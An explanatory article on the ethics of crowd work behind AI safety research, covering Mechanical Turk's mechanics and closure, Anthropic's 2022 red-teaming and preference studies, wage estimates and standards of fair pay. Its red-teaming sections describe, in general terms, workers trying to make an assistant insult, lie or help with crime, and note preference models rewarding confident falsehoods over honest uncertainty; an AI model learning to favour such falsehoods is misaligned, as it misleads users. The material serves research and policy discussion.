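# The Ethics of Crowdsourced Data for AI Safety Research: Pay, Rejected Work and Worker Demographics

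## How do crowd workers supply data for AI safety research?

Crowd work is paid work that a company or researcher splits into short tasks and offers online to a large pool of people, usually independent contractors. AI safety research, the effort to find and prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems, relies heavily on these workers. They try to provoke chatbots into bad behaviour, judge which of two answers is better, sort text into categories and answer surveys. Whoever posts the tasks decides how much to pay, whether to pay for finished work, and who may do the tasks. Each of these decisions can wrong the workers and distort the data.

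Most of what researchers know about crowd workers' pay, rejected work and demographics comes from one marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, it was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human chess master hidden inside. The details of how the marketplace worked still matter, because the evidence is hard to understand without them.

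### The life of a task

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a *requester* was the researcher or company that posted work and judged the result. The requester wrote the instructions, set the reward and decided how long a worker could hold a task before it went back to the pool. Amazon called each unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT.

Unless the requester added filters, any active worker could accept any task, according to *Selecting eligible workers*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A requester could restrict a task to workers in certain countries or US states, workers with a minimum number of accepted tasks, or adults who had agreed to view offensive material. Requesters could also create their own filters, such as a score for workers' accuracy on the requester's earlier tasks. A worker had to pass every filter on a task to accept it.

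The most ethically important filter is the *approval rate*, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters accepted. The AWS guide gives a minimum of 95% as an example. Because one rejection can lower the rate of a worker with few submissions by many percentage points, the system gave everyone with fewer than 100 submissions a rate of 100%. Newcomers therefore passed a 95% filter, and requesters who wanted workers with a track record also had to set a minimum number of accepted tasks. This protection ended at 100 submissions, when a worker could have at most five rejections and still pass the filter.

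Amazon also ran a filter called Masters, a status it granted automatically using statistical models that drew on workers' approval rates, time on the platform and variety of tasks done. Workers could not apply for it, and Amazon could take it away. *Selecting worker requirements*, a guide from CloudResearch, which sells recruitment tools to researchers, put the extra fee for Masters workers at 5%. CloudResearch warned that the filter slowed recruitment because most workers lacked the status, and it knew of no evidence that Masters were worth the fee for basic surveys.

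A worker who met the conditions accepted the task, completed it against a visible timer and submitted it. Returning an unfinished task did not harm the worker's record. Once work was submitted, the requester could approve it, reject it, or do nothing.

Approval released the payment, and the requester could add a bonus. *Rejection* cancelled the payment and, as CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* describes, lowered the worker's approval rate. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, which bound both sides, requesters promised not to reject work without good cause. Amazon took no responsibility for settling disputes, so a worker who objected could only write to the requester. The agreement also gave the requester ownership of the work as soon as the worker had done it, with no exception for rejected work.

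AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only when a worker had clearly made no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise workers for mistakes caused by unclear instructions. Requesters could reverse a rejection within 30 days of the submission. Researchers could always pay for work and still leave it out of their analysis, which they call *exclusion*.

If a requester neither approved nor rejected a worker's submission, the system approved it automatically after a delay set for that task, and the worker was paid. *Basics of how to be a good requester*, by the Mechanical Turk workers' organisation Turkopticon, gives the default delay as 30 days and argues that seven should be more than enough for any checking. It says that during the delay workers do not know whether they will be paid, and often do not know how long the delay is.

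### What safety researchers ask workers to do

Crowd workers do four kinds of work that matter for AI safety. The first is red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system behave badly in order to find and fix its faults. The worker chats with a model to get it to insult someone, lie, or help with a crime. The researcher receives a transcript, often with the worker's own judgment of whether the attack succeeded.

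Preference comparisons require less imagination from workers. A worker sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one, or the more harmful one. Researchers train models on the resulting records, which are called preference data.

In labelling, workers read other people's material and assign it a score or a category, such as hate speech, incitement to violence or advice on self-harm. Researchers use the labels to count the kinds of harm in a dataset or to train software to detect them. Both labelling and red teaming can involve hours of working with disturbing text, and *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) cites research that links such work to burnout, anxiety and depression.

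In surveys and experiments, unlike in other crowd work for AI safety, the workers are the subjects of the research. A researcher might ask which AI risks worry them, or show half of them an AI-written argument and measure whether their views change. At universities, an ethics board usually reviews such studies. Software can't easily replace the human participants. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested how well one version of a model could run online influence campaigns. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of human ones, in its *System Card* (2026), the document on safety tests that accompanied the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

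### How a choice becomes a training signal

Preference data shape a model's behaviour the most, and only a few steps separate a worker's click from that behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for an early Anthropic assistant.

The worker writes a message, the system returns two replies, and the worker picks one. The researchers then train a second language model, the preference model, which reads a reply and outputs a single number. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two replies. The preference model's prediction that a worker will prefer A is

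P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the preference model gave to the worker's choice. Suppose the model puts A one point ahead. If the worker chose A, the penalty is about 0.31. If the worker chose B, it is about 1.31, and training adjusts the model to narrow the lead. Repeating this over tens of thousands of pairs yields a model that predicts the workers' choices.

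The next step is to train the assistant itself. The assistant generates replies, and the preference model scores them. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, then uses the scores as the reward. Workers do not need to read these replies, so a few thousand hours of human judgement can influence millions of machine-written answers.

So the assistant learns the workers' preferences, including their mistakes. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, although they did tell them that lying was not helpful. The workers still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The preference models' worst mistakes on a set of test cases were similar: they scored thorough-sounding replies containing false statements above honest admissions of ignorance. Bai and colleagues also found that the scores predict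 human preferences reliably, but only for people whom their pool of crowd workers represents well.

### Two Anthropic studies from 2022

Two Anthropic papers describe how these parts worked together on Mechanical Turk in more detail than AI companies usually give. The two teams overlapped and worked with the same family of models.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked workers to make an AI assistant "behave badly". One task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics. Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn, the assistant produced two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one, which became part of the conversation. The instructions suggested four turns per conversation. After each conversation, the worker rated the success of the attack from 0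 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of several models with different safety measures, without telling them which.

Showing workers two replies at every turn gave them twice as many chances to get a harmful one from the model, and it also produced a comparison each time. Workers picked the worse reply, so the researchers trained the preference model to score the other one higher. The researchers did not define "harmful".

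The team recruited 324 workers in the United States. The 307 hired through Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task, and the other 17 came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace where clients can pay by the hour. Together they produced the 38,961 attacks that Anthropic released. Nearly half, 17,739, targeted a single model, because the researchers needed that many comparisons to train the preference model.

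About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Findings attributed to all 324 workers therefore mostly reflect the work of those 50. Payment per task also rewarded speed, and Ganguli and colleagues found workers who reused one template over and over, asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group.

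In a follow-up labelling task, three reviewers read each of 1,000 of the transcripts, scored the attack's success and tagged it with up to two of 20 topics. Agreement on the success scores was weak. The reviewers and the original attacker reached 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. People who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded, so a single worker's label is limited evidence.

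The team used only Upwork freelancers as reviewers, who had to read harmful conversations they had not written. It kept in touch with them on Slack, a group messaging service, and built a preview that let them skip a conversation after a glimpse. After ten tasks, the team sent each reviewer an optional survey about their emotional state, and the answers were more positive than negative.

Bai and colleagues had a longer relationship with their workers, whom they first recruited from US-based Mechanical Turk workers with Masters status. They had also tried the general and international pools and judged the quality considerably lower, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic comparison. Roughly 20 of the Masters workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and kept the workers they liked.

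That left two groups of workers. About 30 "select" workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, regularly received high-priority tasks. A wider pool of Masters workers received mostly red-teaming tasks, on a looser schedule. The researchers talked to the select group every day on Slack, where they announced tasks, discussed hard cases and heard about faults. When workers reported that one type of model answered more slowly, the researchers raised the pay for conversations with it. They also frequently paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems, because these workers were paid per task and lost money whenever the software stalled. Upwork workers didn't need these bonuses because they were paid by the hour.

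The resulting datasets held about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. If the 20 most active workers kept up their 80% share, they averaged around 6,500 comparisons each. Bai and colleagues did not screen workers for agreement with the researchers. A later check of about 320 samples found that workers and researchers agreed roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team still achieved its training results, so noisy labels evidently do not ruin a preference model, but they do not settle what is harmful.

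### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers could keep using it, but The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that the service would get no new features. Within a month Amazon announced a complete shutdown, and the marketplace closed on 30 September.

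In its notice, Amazon said only that it had decided to shut down Mechanical Turk "following an assessment" of its services. A worker-organiser from Turkopticon described the platform as "in decline" while competitors gained ground, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

Under Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had 30 days after Mechanical Turk closed, until 30 October, to approve or reject outstanding work and pay bonuses. The system automatically approved any work they had not reviewed by then. Workers still lost the payment for work rejected during that month, although their approval rates no longer affected which tasks they could do. Amazon extended the deadline for workers to confirm how they wanted to receive their money from October to 30 November. Two other Amazon services for labelling data and reviewing AI output,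 SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to Mechanical Turk workers on the day of the closure.

The platform once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman, who wrote *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), worked on the platform full time, having turned to it in 2015 when illness made it necessary to work from home. Amazon and its supporters have argued that the company never meant it to provide a full-time job. Kauffman replies that many of the platform's workers were caregivers, single parents or people with disabilities, who had few other ways to earn.

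### Where the work has gone

Two kinds of business have taken over from Mechanical Turk. Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect are the most similar to it. On both, a researcher posts a study, sets filters for who may take part and reviews the submissions. These platforms work well for academic surveys and experiments.

Large AI companies increasingly get their training data from specialised firms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen that recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists for clients such as OpenAI and Meta. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, an older labelling company. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients.

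*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer at Mercor questioned her about her CV, and the job offer required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

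Those lists of criteria serve a similar purpose to the two-way choice in 2022. Software can check automatically whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging them. Katya's next project was closer to the old labelling. She rated conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English.

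Mechanical Turk workers feared losing income through rejected work, but her account, a single case told to a journalist, suggests that workers can also lose it when a project is cancelled. Her first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

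Outsiders cannot tell how many people at such firms do safety work or who they are. In the 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it uses "data work platforms" to find workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It said it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. It did not disclose the platforms, countries, number of workers or rates of pay. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave the company no credit for disclosing where its new human-made data come from, what instructions the people who make them receive, or how much they earn. Anthropic answered the question about sources by saying that it uses internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. Four years earlier, its researchers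 had published the platforms, the number of workers, the price per task and a demographic survey.

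## What do crowd workers earn per hour?

Requesters pay by the task, so calculating an hourly wage requires measuring how long the work takes. Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 per red-teaming task. A worker who finished in half an hour would have made $15 to $19 an hour, and one who needed an hour and a half would have made about $5 to $6. A worker's *effective hourly wage* is their pay divided by all the time the work took, but researchers disagree about whether that time includes looking for the next task or starting one that turns out to be broken.

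The best-known estimates for Mechanical Turk run from $1.77 to almost $7 an hour. Much of that gap comes from differences in counting.

### 3.8 million logged tasks

The lowest estimates come from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017; usually cited as 2018). The team were university researchers, one of whom also belonged to the workers' forum Turker Nation. They used logs from a browser plugin that workers could install to see how much tasks paid per hour. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plugin recorded when 2,676 workers accepted 3.8 million tasks and when they submitted or returned them.

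Hara and colleagues timed the work in three ways. Suppose, for example, that a worker accepts two 10-cent tasks at noon and submits one at 12:02 and the other at 12:04. The worker spends 30 seconds finding a third 10-cent task and two minutes doing it.

- Timing each task separately, from acceptance to submission, gives 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 minutes. Thirty cents for 8 minutes is $2.25 an hour. This method counts the first two minutes twice.
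- Merging tasks that overlap gives 6 minutes, or $3.00 an hour.
- Merging tasks less than a minute apart as well, so that the short search counts as work, gives 6.5 minutes, or $2.77 an hour.

For each method, the researchers calculated hourly pay per task (or per block of merged tasks) and per worker. They counted returned tasks as working time with no pay.

| Way of counting time | Median task or block | Mean task or block | Median worker | Mean worker |
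|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | $2.54 | $5.66 | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Overlapping tasks merged | $3.18 | $6.19 | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Overlaps and gaps under a minute merged | $1.77 | $4.80 | $1.99 | $3.32 |

Later papers quote $2.54, $1.77 and $3.13 from this study. All three come from the top row, which excludes the time between tasks. The median task paid $2.54 an hour, but the median worker averaged $1.77 because a small number of workers did a large number of the better-paid tasks. The mean across workers was $3.13 because a few earned far more than the rest. The bottom row also contains $1.77, but only by coincidence, as the median for blocks of work that include short gaps.

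Hara and colleagues write in their introduction that the median worker earns $1.77 an hour and that the median rises to $3.18 if one ignores unpaid work, but the $3.18 figure is for blocks of tasks rather than workers. Among workers, leaving out the short gaps raises the median only from $1.99 to $2.11.

Counting overlapping minutes more than once lowers the estimated hourly wage. The logged tasks add up to about 144,000 hours, but merging the overlaps leaves about 98,000. Workers earned an average of $95.96 each over an average of 54 logged hours, or $1.78 an hour. Dividing the same earnings by the merged hours gives about $2.60 an hour.

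By the first method, 111 workers (4.2%) averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Experience does not explain their higher pay, since half of them had logged 12 tasks or fewer.

Many requesters paid better than these numbers suggest. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed work and the median requester $4.57, but a few low-paying requesters posted a huge number of tasks, one of them more than 400,000. Much of the worst-paid work was transcription, with medians of $1.24 an hour for data and $1.13 for images. The category closest to AI safety work, which includes rating articles and sorting images, had a median of $8.94. Surveys had a median of $4.88.

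The logs came only from workers who chose to install the plugin, and Hara and colleagues suspected that highly experienced workers had less use for it. The researchers also did not know where the workers lived, so the group they compared with a US minimum wage probably included many people in other countries. The team later surveyed workers to study how pay differed by characteristics such as country, in *Worker demographics and earnings on amazon mechanical turk* (Hara, Milland and colleagues, 2019). According to UCLA Anderson Review, eight Democratic members of Congress cited the $1.77 median from the earlier study in a letter to the heads of companies including OpenAI, Alphabet and Anthropic.

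### A survey that disputes the picture

In *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) argued that journalists and academics had wrongly portrayed Mechanical Turk workers as poor, abused and paid pennies. All five authors worked for CloudResearch, which would have lost business if researchers had abandoned the platform. They disclosed this and published their data and analysis code.

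Most earlier surveys were open to whoever took the task first, which favoured the most active workers. Moss and colleagues instead used CloudResearch's database to list the 43,274 people who had completed at least one task in October and November 2019. They divided the list into four levels of experience and invited people at random from each. In December 2019, 2,026 US adults answered the first survey, and 2,068 people answered a second in March 2020. Response rates in the first survey ranged from 11% among people with fewer than 100 completed tasks to 57% among those with more than 5,000.

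The researchers estimated wages in two ways. First, they asked participants how much people *can* earn per hour, because they considered people's reports of their own earnings unreliable. The median answer was $6.48 and the mean $10.41, though they acknowledged that this wording might push the estimates up. Second, they calculated pay from the start and end times of more than 26 million completed tasks in CloudResearch's database. Mean pay rose from $5.48 an hour in late 2015 to $6.85 at the end of 2019, still below the federal minimum wage.

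Moss and colleagues called Hara and colleagues' well-known $2 figure an outlier. The two teams disagree mainly about which average describes the platform, since their numbers are close when they measure the same thing. Hara and colleagues' mean hourly pay per task was $5.66, or $6.53 without unpaid tasks. Most of their data come from late 2015 to the end of 2016.

Moss and colleagues preferred the mean because a median ignores rare but well-paid tasks. In their example, a worker who does nine tasks for $1 each and one for $20 has a median of $1 per task but earns $2.90 per task on average. This is a fair objection to the median task wage of $2.54, but it doesn't apply to the median worker wage of $1.77. Hara and colleagues calculated that figure by dividing each worker's total pay, including pay from any well-paid tasks, by their total time, then taking the median across workers.

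About 56% of participants described Mechanical Turk as paid leisure, 37% as part-time work and 7.5% as full-time work. Most (69%) spent the money on non-essentials, while 20% used it for essential living expenses. Participants rated their own finances much as Americans in Gallup polls did, with 47% calling them good or excellent, compared with 49% nationally. But 65% said they were underpaid, compared with 43% nationally. The median participant said another job would have to pay $20 an hour for them to give up Mechanical Turk. Working from home and flexible hours were the most common reasons for doing the work.

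Participants were mostly positive about how they were treated. Nine in ten were satisfied with the amount of stress. On average, participants said that 85% of requesters had treated them fairly and honestly, compared with 74% of other employers, although a programming mistake meant that everyone rated requesters first. The median estimate was 1% for both the share of tasks that requesters had rejected and the share with disturbing content. The averages were higher, at about 6% and 7%, because a minority reported much larger shares.

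These results are good evidence that most US account holders were not destitute, but weaker evidence about the people who did most of the work. By design, only 11% of the sample had completed more than 5,000 tasks, whereas a small minority of workers produced most of the attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming project. Moss and colleagues reweighted the answers by each group's share of completed tasks and report that their main conclusions held. Reweighting could not account for people who had already left because of low pay or bad treatment, since the list covered only workers active that autumn.

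### Time without pay

The wage estimates also differ in which unpaid time they include. Hara and colleagues' figures include time spent on returned tasks but not long searches for tasks. CloudResearch's estimate of $6.85 an hour includes only time spent on completed tasks.

Workers returned about 13% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' data, perhaps sometimes because the instructions were unclear or the page was broken. These returns took up 45,778 hours, almost a third of all logged time, and the researchers concluded that they reduced wages more than any other kind of unpaid work. They probably overestimated the effect, because they removed the shortest and longest 5% of submitted tasks but kept every returned one. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean more than six minutes, so a few very long records account for most of the hours. The plugin did not track typing or mouse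 movements, so it could not distinguish time spent working from time when a worker had simply left the tab open.

Gaps of up to a minute between tasks added about 4,600 hours, a total that excludes longer searches. Rejected work took up only 240 hours, 0.7% of the time spent on tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded. Workers may have kept that number low by returning tasks they feared a requester would reject. The logs also contain about 23,000 tasks with no reward, typically screening questionnaires that workers had to fill in before getting paid work.

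Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, measured unpaid time more directly. For a week, 100 Mechanical Turk workers used a plugin that timed their activity on every part of the site, including search pages, messages to requesters and the earnings page. It counted time only while the worker was scrolling, typing or clicking. The median worker spent 1 hour 7 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities. Counting the unpaid time lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour.

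Working on tasks that expired before the worker could submit them took the most unpaid time, at a median of 4.5 minutes a day, followed by watching for new tasks. Toxtli and colleagues left out breaks and time spent reading instructions, because researchers disagree about whether these are paid work, and the plugin could not record time spent on workers' forums on other sites. Their estimate of unpaid work is therefore low by design. A survey cited in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) found 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, or 23% of working time, compared with 33% in the plugin data.

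Of the 100 workers, 41 lived in the United States and 45 in India. The median US worker earned $11.90 a day for just under two hours of paid and unpaid work, or roughly $6 an hour. The same calculation for India gives about $3. Both estimates are higher than the study's overall figure of $2.83 because dividing one median by another is imprecise, so they are useful only for comparing the two countries. They suggest that a single worldwide figure understates what US workers earned.

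### Working up to 5,000 tasks

Workers did some badly paid tasks to qualify for better ones, because many requesters required a minimum number of accepted tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, called the work of reaching that minimum "qualification labour".

About 19% of tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs required workers to have a minimum number of approved tasks. Median pay for these tasks was $4.14 an hour, compared with $2.54 for all tasks. Kummerfeld looked for the usual minimum in Amazon's own blog, workers' forums, university courses and guides for researchers. The minimum varied, but 5,000 or more was common. One forum advised newcomers to focus on getting approvals for their first 1,000 tasks and to worry less about money.

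The time workers take to reach 5,000 accepted tasks is much less certain than the precise estimate suggests. Reddit posts put it at anywhere from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months across several threads. The paper's abstract describes this as 2.25 months of full-time effort, but the calculation in the text assumes 20 hours a week. That comes to almost 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work, at 140 seconds per task. At $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $900 less over those hours than at the federal minimum wage. Hourly wage estimates include these tasks but do not show that workers had to accept the low rate to advance.

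Kummerfeld also tested how workers with different records performed on two language tasks and concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 without much loss of quality. Even a careful requester can find it hard to hit an hourly pay target. Both tasks were meant to pay $12 an hour, but workers who reviewed them online reported earning $7.88 to $14.59 an hour for one and $22.15 to $50.53 for the other.

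### Pay at the newer data firms

Since Mechanical Turk's decline, most of the evidence has come from campaigners and journalists, because data firms and their clients publish little about pay. The fullest US source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America and was organising some of these workers. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September.

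Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' networks, which probably drew people with grievances. Most respondents worked for contractors such as Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, which supply labour to large technology companies. A few used Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

The median wage was $15 an hour, about twice the federal minimum, for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, full-time employees $21.00 and independent contractors $20.50, though the contractor figure is based on only 21 people. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Some workers have raised their pay by organising. Google's search raters won a raise in 2023 that took some of them from $10 to $14 an hour.

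Crowd workers still put in unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone working the median hours at the median wage of $15 an hour, three unpaid hours a week lower hourly pay to about $13.60, and eight lower it to about $11.80. More than half of respondents were not paid for taking project qualification tests, and 56% of contractors were not paid for training.

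A former Outlier worker described a project that gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed. Under such terms, the hourly wage for red teaming falls as models get safer, because more attempts fail. By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues paid for completed conversations in 2022, whether or not the attack worked.

Long chains of subcontractors reduce pay further. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, provides workers who rate and rewrite the output of Google's AI products. The Nation (2025) reported that workers hired through staffing agencies made about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their share.

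The available reports on data workers outside the United States describe low pay but rarely give an hourly figure. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite research on low wages among data workers in Kenya, India, Venezuela and the Philippines. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, describes a 2025 report by the news outlet Equal Times in which workers labelling data for Scale AI in the Philippines said they earned less than the legal minimum wage. In January 2026, staff at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better wages.

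The union survey has little information on pay at the other end of the market, where firms such as Mercor recruit professionals. It excluded two much higher hourly wages from its median as outliers. Its interviews suggest that experts don't always get specialist work. One respondent with a PhD said that a company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees.

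## What rate of pay is fair?

Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) distinguish two views of fair pay for crowd workers. On the first, a flat price per finished piece is fair because the result is what counts. On the second, pay should follow working time because some people live on this income and need a certain amount per hour. Most proposals take the second view and convert an hourly rate into a price per task, but they differ on which rate to use.

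### Five standards

The least demanding standard is the market rate, the lowest price at which enough workers will take the task. Hara and colleagues showed that this rate was usually well below the federal minimum wage on Mechanical Turk.

In a competitive market, an employer who underpays loses workers to rivals, which is some reason to think the going rate is fair. But requesters who underpaid on Mechanical Turk lost very few workers. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) compared the pay for more than 600,000 batches of tasks with how quickly workers took them, and re-analysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, so a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of workers, and one who halved it would lose about 7%.

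Economists call this kind of power over wages monopsony. In the textbook model, a profit-maximizing employer pays workers a share e / (1 + e) of what their work is worth, where e is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, the share is about 9%. Academics don't run surveys for profit and the formula is crude, but it shows that a low going rate is poor evidence that the work is worth little.

A second standard is the legal minimum wage where the researcher is. Minimum wage laws generally don't cover independent contractors, so for crowd work this is a moral benchmark rather than a legal requirement. Ganguli and colleagues used it when they compared their red teamers' pay with California's minimum, then $15 an hour. A researcher who would owe a local assistant $15 an hour arguably shouldn't pay a remote worker less for the same work. The standard is also easy to apply, since researchers know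 their own local law and can pay everyone in a study the same. Its weakness is that a laboratory in Texas could pay a worker in Seattle $7.25 an hour, far below Seattle's own minimum.

The legal minimum where the worker lives avoids that problem. The economist Arindrajit Dube, a co-author of the monopsony study, writes in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* that the US federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009 and that 20 states still had no higher minimum in 2025. Minimums in the other 30 averaged $14.44 and ranged from $8.75 in West Virginia to $16.66 in Washington. Under this standard, two people doing the same task in the same study could be owed $7.25 and $16.66 an hour, and requesters would have a reason to recruit in states with low minimums. Paying the higher of the researcher's and the worker's minimum would remove that incentive, but requesters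 would have to run a separate study for each state or pay everyone the top rate.

A living wage is based on what a household needs. A worker who needs $40,000 a year before tax must earn $19.23 an hour if paid for 40 hours every week, or $26.53 if paid for 29 hours, the median in the TechEquity and AWU-CWA survey. The rate also depends on where the worker lives and whom they support. This standard suits data firms that keep people on projects for months and control their hours. It is harder to apply to a ten-minute survey, because the researcher has no influence over the rest of the worker's week.

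Under the principle of equal pay for equal work, pay does not depend on location. If a worker in California gets $15 an hour for comparing chatbot answers, a worker in India should too, because the researcher gains as much from either. Critics reply that a dollar buys more in India, so equal pay in dollars gives workers unequal standards of living. Some requesters may also recruit in poorer countries only because they can pay less there. The principle does not determine what the shared rate should be. Paying the same amount per task also does not guarantee equal hourly pay, because someone working in a second language may need longer.

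The table shows the price of a ten-minute task under each of these standards, before platform fees. It includes Prolific's minimum and recommended rates. The legal minimums are for 2025, and the living wage comes from the worked example above.

| Standard | Per hour | Per ten-minute task | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Mechanical Turk task, 2014–2017 | $2.54 | $0.42 | $423 |
| US federal minimum | $7.25 | $1.21 | $1,208 |
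| Prolific's minimum | $8.00 | $1.33 | $1,333 |
| Prolific's recommended rate | $12.00 | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| Average minimum in the 30 higher states | $14.44 | $2.41 | $2,407 |
| Washington State minimum | $16.66 | $2.78 | $2,777 |
| Living wage example, 29 paid hours a week | $26.53 | $4.42 | $4,422 |

Prolific's $8 minimum is above the federal minimum wage but below the minimum wage in all 30 states that set theirs higher than the federal one. The comparison also makes contractor pay look better than it is, because US employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on top of wages and contractors must cover that share themselves. An employee on $15 an hour costs the employer about $16.15, before any benefits.

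### Is low pay exploitation?

In Brookings' *Can crowdsourcing be ethical?*, the political scientist Vanessa Williamson argues that crowdsourced research is exploitative and offers her own as an example. As a graduate student at Harvard, she paid hundreds of poor Americans the equivalent of about $2 an hour to answer surveys on Mechanical Turk. The pay was legal, and the university's ethics board had approved the research.

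Her argument depends on who was doing the work. About a fifth of workers completed about 80% of the tasks and spent more than 15 hours a week on the site. About one worker in five earned less than $20,000 a year, and more than one in ten US workers used the money to cover basic needs. Williamson describes "Marjorie", a 53-year-old in Indiana who could no longer work after a bad fall. Marjorie said she answered surveys for about eight hours a day and made about $100 a month, on top of $189 in food stamps. If she did this 20 days a month, she earned about 63 cents an hour. That is far below any measured average, but it rests on her own rough estimates, and the hours may include a lot of waiting.

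Low pay alone does not amount to exploitation. Williamson also has to show that researchers take unfair advantage of people in a weak position, and she points out that many workers had few other job options, worked alone and anonymously, and could hardly organise for better wages. Her case is stronger because paying more was easy. She later paid each of her more than 1,400 participants a bonus that raised the rate to $10 an hour. By her calculation, raising the price of a three-minute survey from 20 to 50 cents costs an extra $240 for 800 people. That example slightly understates the cost of her own increase, since 20 cents for three minutes is already $4 an hour. At $2 an hour, 20 cents pays for six minutes, and reaching $10 an hour would cost an extra $640 for 800 people. Even so, the difference would be small for most research budgets.

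The most common reply is that workers consent to the pay and benefit from it. Nobody had to accept a 20-cent survey, and those who did presumably preferred it to their alternatives. Researchers have no duty to run surveys, so it seems odd to say a survey that leaves every participant slightly better off is worse than no survey. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim.

Critics answer that this argument leaves out a third option, which is to run the survey and pay more. Both sides can accept that the worker gains and still disagree about whether a researcher who chooses to deal with someone in need must share the benefits fairly. People who believe in this duty will give the worker's consent little weight, because a person without a better offer will agree to very poor terms. People who reject it will think Williamson owed her participants only honest terms and prompt payment, so she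 met her obligations at $2 an hour.

Another reply is that workers accept lower pay in return for flexibility, which was the main attraction of Mechanical Turk in the CloudResearch survey. This helps to explain why a lawyer might answer surveys in the evening for $6 an hour. It is less reassuring about people who have to work from home because they are ill or care for relatives, since the same constraint makes flexibility valuable to them and weakens their bargaining position. Most participants in the survey still felt underpaid, so they did not see flexibility as full compensation.

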